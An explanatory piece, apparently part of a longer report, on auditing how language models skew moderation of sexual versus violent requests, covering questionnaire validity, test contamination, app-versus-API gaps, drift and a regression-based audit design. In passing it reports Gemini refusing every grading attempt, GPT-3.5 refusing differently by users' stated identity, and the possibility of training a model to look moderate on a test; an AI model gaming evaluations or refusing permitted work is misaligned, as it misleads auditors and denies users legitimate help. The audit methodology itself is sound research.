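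A stable result can also be wrong. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models 224 new scenarios based on the two axes of the cultural map. The models' ranking stayed stable across topics, roles and languages, even though their scores shifted by more than 20 per cent of the scale. A claim that one model is more traditional than another is therefore safer than a claim that its score matches Poland's. But the main test always printed the options in the same order. In 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify the option that earned a point, that option came second. A model that tended to choose the second option would consistently score high, and its rank would look reliable. The team's pilot found no substantial order effect, but its details are missing from their records.

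An audit can tell real skew from a test artefact by asking every question in both directions, in both orders and in several wordings. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which swapping the order improved accuracy slightly more than spending the same money on extra repeats. Some repeats are still necessary, and Libovický recommends dozens per question. Khan and colleagues advise researchers to register their plan in advance, since anyone who tries ten formats can publish only the one with the most striking result.

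### Scores that do not predict conduct

Even a questionnaire score that never changes may be a poor predictor of what a model will do. Nunes, Almeida and colleagues showed this early on in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024). They gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 the original moral foundations questionnaire, which asks about values in the abstract, and 68 short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as an athlete taking a shortcut to win a marathon. In people, the abstract scores account for 17 to 38 per cent of the variation in how harshly they judge such cases. In the two models, the figure was mostly below 8 per cent. Claude's purity score was related to its judgements of every kind of wrongdoing, including cheating and disloyalty, so it was a poor measure of purity in particular.

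The comparison with people is somewhat unfair, though. The human figures come from many people with different convictions, while the model figures come from repeated runs of one model, which differ mostly by chance. Even a model with perfectly consistent values would show a weak link between two sets of random fluctuations.

Jung and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing different models. They gave each model purity dilemmas from Reddit advice forums and had GPT-4o judge whether the model's advice favoured purity. Models with higher purity scores on the questionnaire were, at best, only slightly more likely to give such advice. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions on sensitive topics may trigger safety training that a request for practical advice does not.

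Another explanation is that models tend to agree or disagree with statements regardless of their content. Many questionnaires include pairs of opposites, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". Didenko and colleagues summarise research on 56 models in which scores on the two kinds of statement correlated negatively in people, as they should, but positively in models (0.61 to 0.81). Such habits explained 81 to 90 per cent of the variation in models' answers, compared with 9 to 16 per cent in people's.

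A model's tendency to agree is a serious problem for the newer purity scale, in the MFQ-2, because agreeing with any of its six statements raises the score. A model that agrees with most things will appear to care about chastity. Comparing its purity score with its scores on the other five scales would help, but an auditor who wants to know how the model behaves should send it the kinds of request that users send and observe its responses.

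### Questionnaires in the training text

Models have probably also read the best-known questionnaires. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on four of them, including the original moral foundations questionnaire. When they hid the most important word in each statement, GPT-5 restored it 79 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 39 per cent for all the models. When asked to choose answers that would produce a particular score, GPT-5 missed the target by 0.10 points on average, whereas random answers would miss by about two. A developer could therefore train a model to look moderate on such a test without changing its other behaviour.

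Some of the evidence for memorisation is weaker than it first appears. The models matched statements to the right trait with an average score of 0.94 out of 1, but anyone who understands English can guess that a statement about chastity belongs to purity. When the models were asked to recite a statement from its number alone, their text was on average no closer to the original than a plain definition of the trait would be. The moral questionnaire was also less contaminated than popular tests of personality and values. The models' ability to hit a target score on request doesn't show that memory distorts their ordinary answers.

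An auditor can still avoid the problem by writing new questions and keeping them private until the test is over, but nobody will have surveyed the public with them. *GYROval* has new scenarios but no human answers, so it can rank models but can't match them to a population. A proper audit has to include its own survey that puts the new questions to the public.

### The app and the programming interface

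Most researchers reach models through an API, an interface that lets their programs send thousands of requests. Most of the public uses an app or a website, where the company can add its own instructions and filters. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent the same 100 provocative statements through both routes to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 during one week in October 2025. The table shows the number of statements for which each judge considered one route stricter.

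| Judge | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |
| Two human annotators | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

All the judges rated the websites stricter than the API more often than the reverse, but they disagreed widely about how often. A separate classifier, which scored each reply individually, found the opposite for Gemini, labelling 89 per cent of the API's replies as moderated and 78 per cent of the website's. The two annotators also co-wrote the paper and made their decisions together.

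The gap was widest for sexuality and gender, where GPT-4o rated Gemini's website stricter than its API seven times as often as the reverse. But the category had only 20 statements, so the ratio seems to mean seven statements against one. The study also had no harmless statements for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether the websites are more cautious only about sensitive topics or about everything.

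An auditor should therefore choose the route that fits the question. Someone who wants to know what ordinary users experience has to test the app, even if that means typing requests by hand, as Lipphardt and colleagues had to do when the sites blocked their software. Someone studying the model itself should use the API or, better still, a downloaded copy. Auditors should report which route they used.

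### Results that go out of date

Companies change their models without announcing it, so an accurate result can be out of date within weeks. AI Watchman, which Dai and colleagues used to ask models to repeat Wikipedia pages, is designed to detect such changes. It covers 421 social issues in 52 categories and uses the same version of each page in every round. It also tests OpenAI's moderation filter separately, which helps show whether a change came from the filter or the model.

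One change it detected was the refusal of abortion pages, which began in September 2025. Another was a rise in GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image, from 20 to 60 per cent between 18 August and 1 September 2025. GPT-5 and the filter showed no such increase. Two auditors testing "OpenAI's position on Israel" that summer could therefore have reached opposite conclusions, depending on the week and the model they tested.

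Each issue has at most ten pages, so that jump represents four pages or fewer. Chance could produce part of it, since GPT-4.1 refused about 5.6 per cent of all pages on some dates but repeated them on others. For DeepSeek in Chinese, the figure was 0.1 per cent. An audit can guard against this by repeating each suspicious request many times, as Dai and colleagues did with the abortion pages.

The system could miss more refusals over time because it detects most of them by searching for phrases such as "I can't repeat", which the researchers collected from each model's first run. If an update changes how a model words its refusals, the recorded refusal rate could fall even if the model refuses just as often. The system also leaves out replies that quietly omit or rewrite part of the page. A long-running audit needs people to read a fresh sample of replies in every round.

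### A full audit

Existing studies have not shown whether a model treats sex more strictly than violence, or whose view of their relative seriousness it reflects. The design below is meant to answer both questions. It combines the precautions above with the survey of requests that earlier tests lacked.

#### Matched requests

The auditor starts with templates that can take sexual, violent or neutral content. In one template, a novelist asks for a 300-word scene in which two adults in a hotel room have sex, fight or play cards. The sexual and violent versions come in several strengths, from a hint to a graphic description. Everything else stays the same, including the length, the setting and the characters' ages. The neutral version shows how often the model refuses for reasons unrelated to sex or violence, such as the request being for fiction.

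People in several countries then read the requests and rate how severe each one is, meaning how objectionable it would be for a program to fulfil it for an adult. They will disagree, as the social media users surveyed by Jiang and colleagues did. The auditor should keep each country's ratings separate, because averaging them would hide the differences the audit is looking for.

Suppose Americans rate a bedroom scene and a stabbing as equally objectionable, at 5 out of 10 each, while Egyptians rate the bedroom scene 8 and the stabbing 4. A model that refuses the bedroom scene more often than the stabbing is stricter about sex, relative to violence, than Americans are, but its balance may be about right by Egyptian standards.

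#### Language, wording and place

If the auditor compares an English request from Stockholm with an Indonesian one from Jakarta, she can't tell whether a difference in the model's answers comes from the language or the city. She has to vary language and location separately. With two languages, three statements of location (Stockholm, Jakarta and none) and three wordings, each request has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 versions. Native speakers should rate the translations again, since a literal translation of a mild English phrase can be vulgar.

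A user's stated background can strongly affect a model's responses. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, put short biographies of invented users before requests to GPT-3.5. The model refused requests for conservative political arguments 76 per cent of the time when the user was liberal and 44 per cent when the user was conservative. It also refused requests for prohibited information more often when the user was a woman. But two sets of biographies describing the same ethnic group could produce different refusal rates for prohibited information, so some apparent effects of identity may come from incidental details. An auditor therefore needs several sentences that place the user in Jakarta, with different names and hobbies.

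Telling the model to answer as an Indonesian would instead produce a country estimate, which can be inaccurate. When Khan and colleagues used such instructions, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from each other. With a prompt optimised by software, the ratio was still 1.94.

#### Grading the replies

Searching for apologies is a poor way to grade replies on a scale from full help to refusal. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave more stock "I'm sorry" refusals when the user had no biography, but did not refuse more often overall. With a biography, it was more likely to change the subject politely. Auditors using a keyword search would have wrongly concluded that GPT-3.5 was stricter with users who had no biography, when only its way of refusing differed.

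A language model can do most of the grading if people check a sample. The grading prompt should not reveal which country's ratings the reply will be compared with. Some models are unsuitable for grading. Lipphardt and colleagues wanted to use Gemini as a judge, but it blocked every attempt on safety grounds. The checkers should come from more than one country, because readers may disagree about whether a scene that ends at the bedroom door is a full answer or a softened one.

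The percentage of replies on which judge and human agree can be misleading, since two careless graders who mark nearly everything "full help" will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In one of Lipphardt and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-4o and the human annotators agreed on whether Gemini's two replies were similar in 80 per cent of cases. Kappa was only 0.30, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 72 per cent agreement. For judgements about moderation, kappa between the human annotators and the two judge models ranged from 0.04 to 0.24. With agreement that low, the judge could easily have produced an apparent difference between countries. An auditor who gets such figures should rewrite the grading instructions and try again before analysing anything.

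#### Finding where the skew enters

To trace a skew to its source, the auditor needs a model whose developer has published both the base and the tuned version. Base models don't reliably follow requests, so she gives the base model the opening of each scene and records how often it continues into sex or violence. She gives the tuned model the same openings as well as the full requests. If the tuned model avoids sex more than violence but the base model doesn't, the skew probably entered during tuning.

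The filter needs to be tested on the tuned model's own replies, to show what users would lose, and on a fixed set of scenes by human writers, in case the model has already left the sex out of its replies.

An auditor can't infer how lopsided the raters' opinions were from a skew that appears during tuning. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models on known mixtures of opinions, such as 70 per cent Democratic and 30 per cent Republican answers. On questions covered by the training, all the models favoured the majority more strongly than the mixture did, by an amount that depended on the training method. A model can also remain skewed after a balanced final stage. When a model already favoured one party, DPO on an even mixture left most of the preference in place, although further imitation of example answers removed it.

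Skews can also pass from one model to another. Liu and colleagues used their trained models to teach smaller ones, which acquired the same preferences even though the teaching material contained no explicit opinion questions. An auditor could therefore find no sexual norms in a small model's tuning data even when the model is strongly skewed.

This kind of experiment is a good way to check the audit itself. The auditor can train several copies of an open model to refuse sexual requests more often than equally severe violent ones, by a different known amount in each copy, and leave one copy unchanged. If the audit can't rank the copies correctly by the size of this gap, she has no reason to trust its results on a commercial model.

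#### The regression

A mixed-effects logistic regression can then separate the influences on refusal. If p is the probability that the model refuses, a version with two languages is:

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁·sexual + β₂·neutral + β₃·severity + β₄·Indonesian + β₅·(sexual × severity) + β₆·(sexual × Indonesian) + β₇·(severity × Indonesian) + u

The variables "sexual", "neutral" and "Indonesian" are 1 when the description applies and 0 otherwise, so violent requests in English are the baseline. Severity is one country's average rating of the request, measured from the midpoint of the range that sexual and violent requests share. The last term, u, is a random effect for each item, which allows for the model refusing one scene unusually often, perhaps because it is set in a school. The auditor can add location, wording and further interactions in the same way.

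The skew, β₁, measures how much more likely the model is to refuse a sexual request than a violent one that people in the chosen country consider equally severe. If the model refuses 50 per cent of the violent requests and 60 per cent of the sexual ones, the odds of refusal are 1 and 1.5, so β₁ is about log 1.5, or 0.41. β₆ shows whether the gap widens in Indonesian. If a model just refuses more requests of both kinds in a language it handles poorly, as may have happened with Zulu, β₄ would be high but β₆ would be near zero.

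To compare populations, the auditor refits the regression with each country's severity ratings. Suppose β₁ is 0.41 with Swedish ratings, 0.05 with Brazilian ones and −0.60 with Egyptian ones. Relative to violence, the model would then be stricter about sex than Swedes, more lenient than Egyptians, and close to Brazilians. It could still refuse far more on both subjects than Brazilians would want, but that would show up in its overall refusal rate, not in β₁.

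The comparison only works where the severity ratings of sexual and violent requests overlap. If Egyptians rate every sexual request above every violent one, there are no equally severe pairs to compare, and the regression has to extrapolate. Unreliable ratings are also a problem. If sexual requests are more severe on average and the ratings measure severity badly, β₁ will include some of the effect of severity, which will look like skew. Matching the requests closely from the start reduces both risks.

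#### How many requests?

Suppose the auditor wants to be able to distinguish a refusal rate of 60 per cent from one of 50 per cent. By convention she accepts a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference that isn't there, and wants an 80 per cent chance of finding one that is. The number of independent requests she needs in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.5, this is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385. Halving the difference to five points would roughly quadruple the number.

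Requests built from the same template are not independent, because a model that refuses one hotel scene will probably refuse the next. The usual correction is to multiply n by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of requests per template and ρ measures how alike results from the same template are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten requests per template and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so each group needs about 1,080 requests from 108 templates.

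Adding more versions of the same few scenes soon stops helping. However many requests the auditor sends, k templates can never give her more information than k/ρ independent requests would. With ρ = 0.2, forty templates are equivalent to at most 200 independent requests. To reach 385, she would need at least 77 templates, even with unlimited rewordings. Repeating an identical request helps even less. Didenko and colleagues ran their 225 items (one was a duplicate) 30 times each with randomness set to zero, and nearly every repeat gave the same answer. Treating all 6,750 replies as independent would have made the margin of error about 5.5 times too small.

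An auditor needs even more requests to test whether the gap between sex and violence differs between two languages. Detecting a ten-point difference in the gap takes about 3,080 requests before allowing for shared templates, compared with 770 for the simple comparison, because there are four groups instead of two and each needs about twice as many requests. Most studies in this field are much too small for that, including those with only five or twenty sexual prompts.
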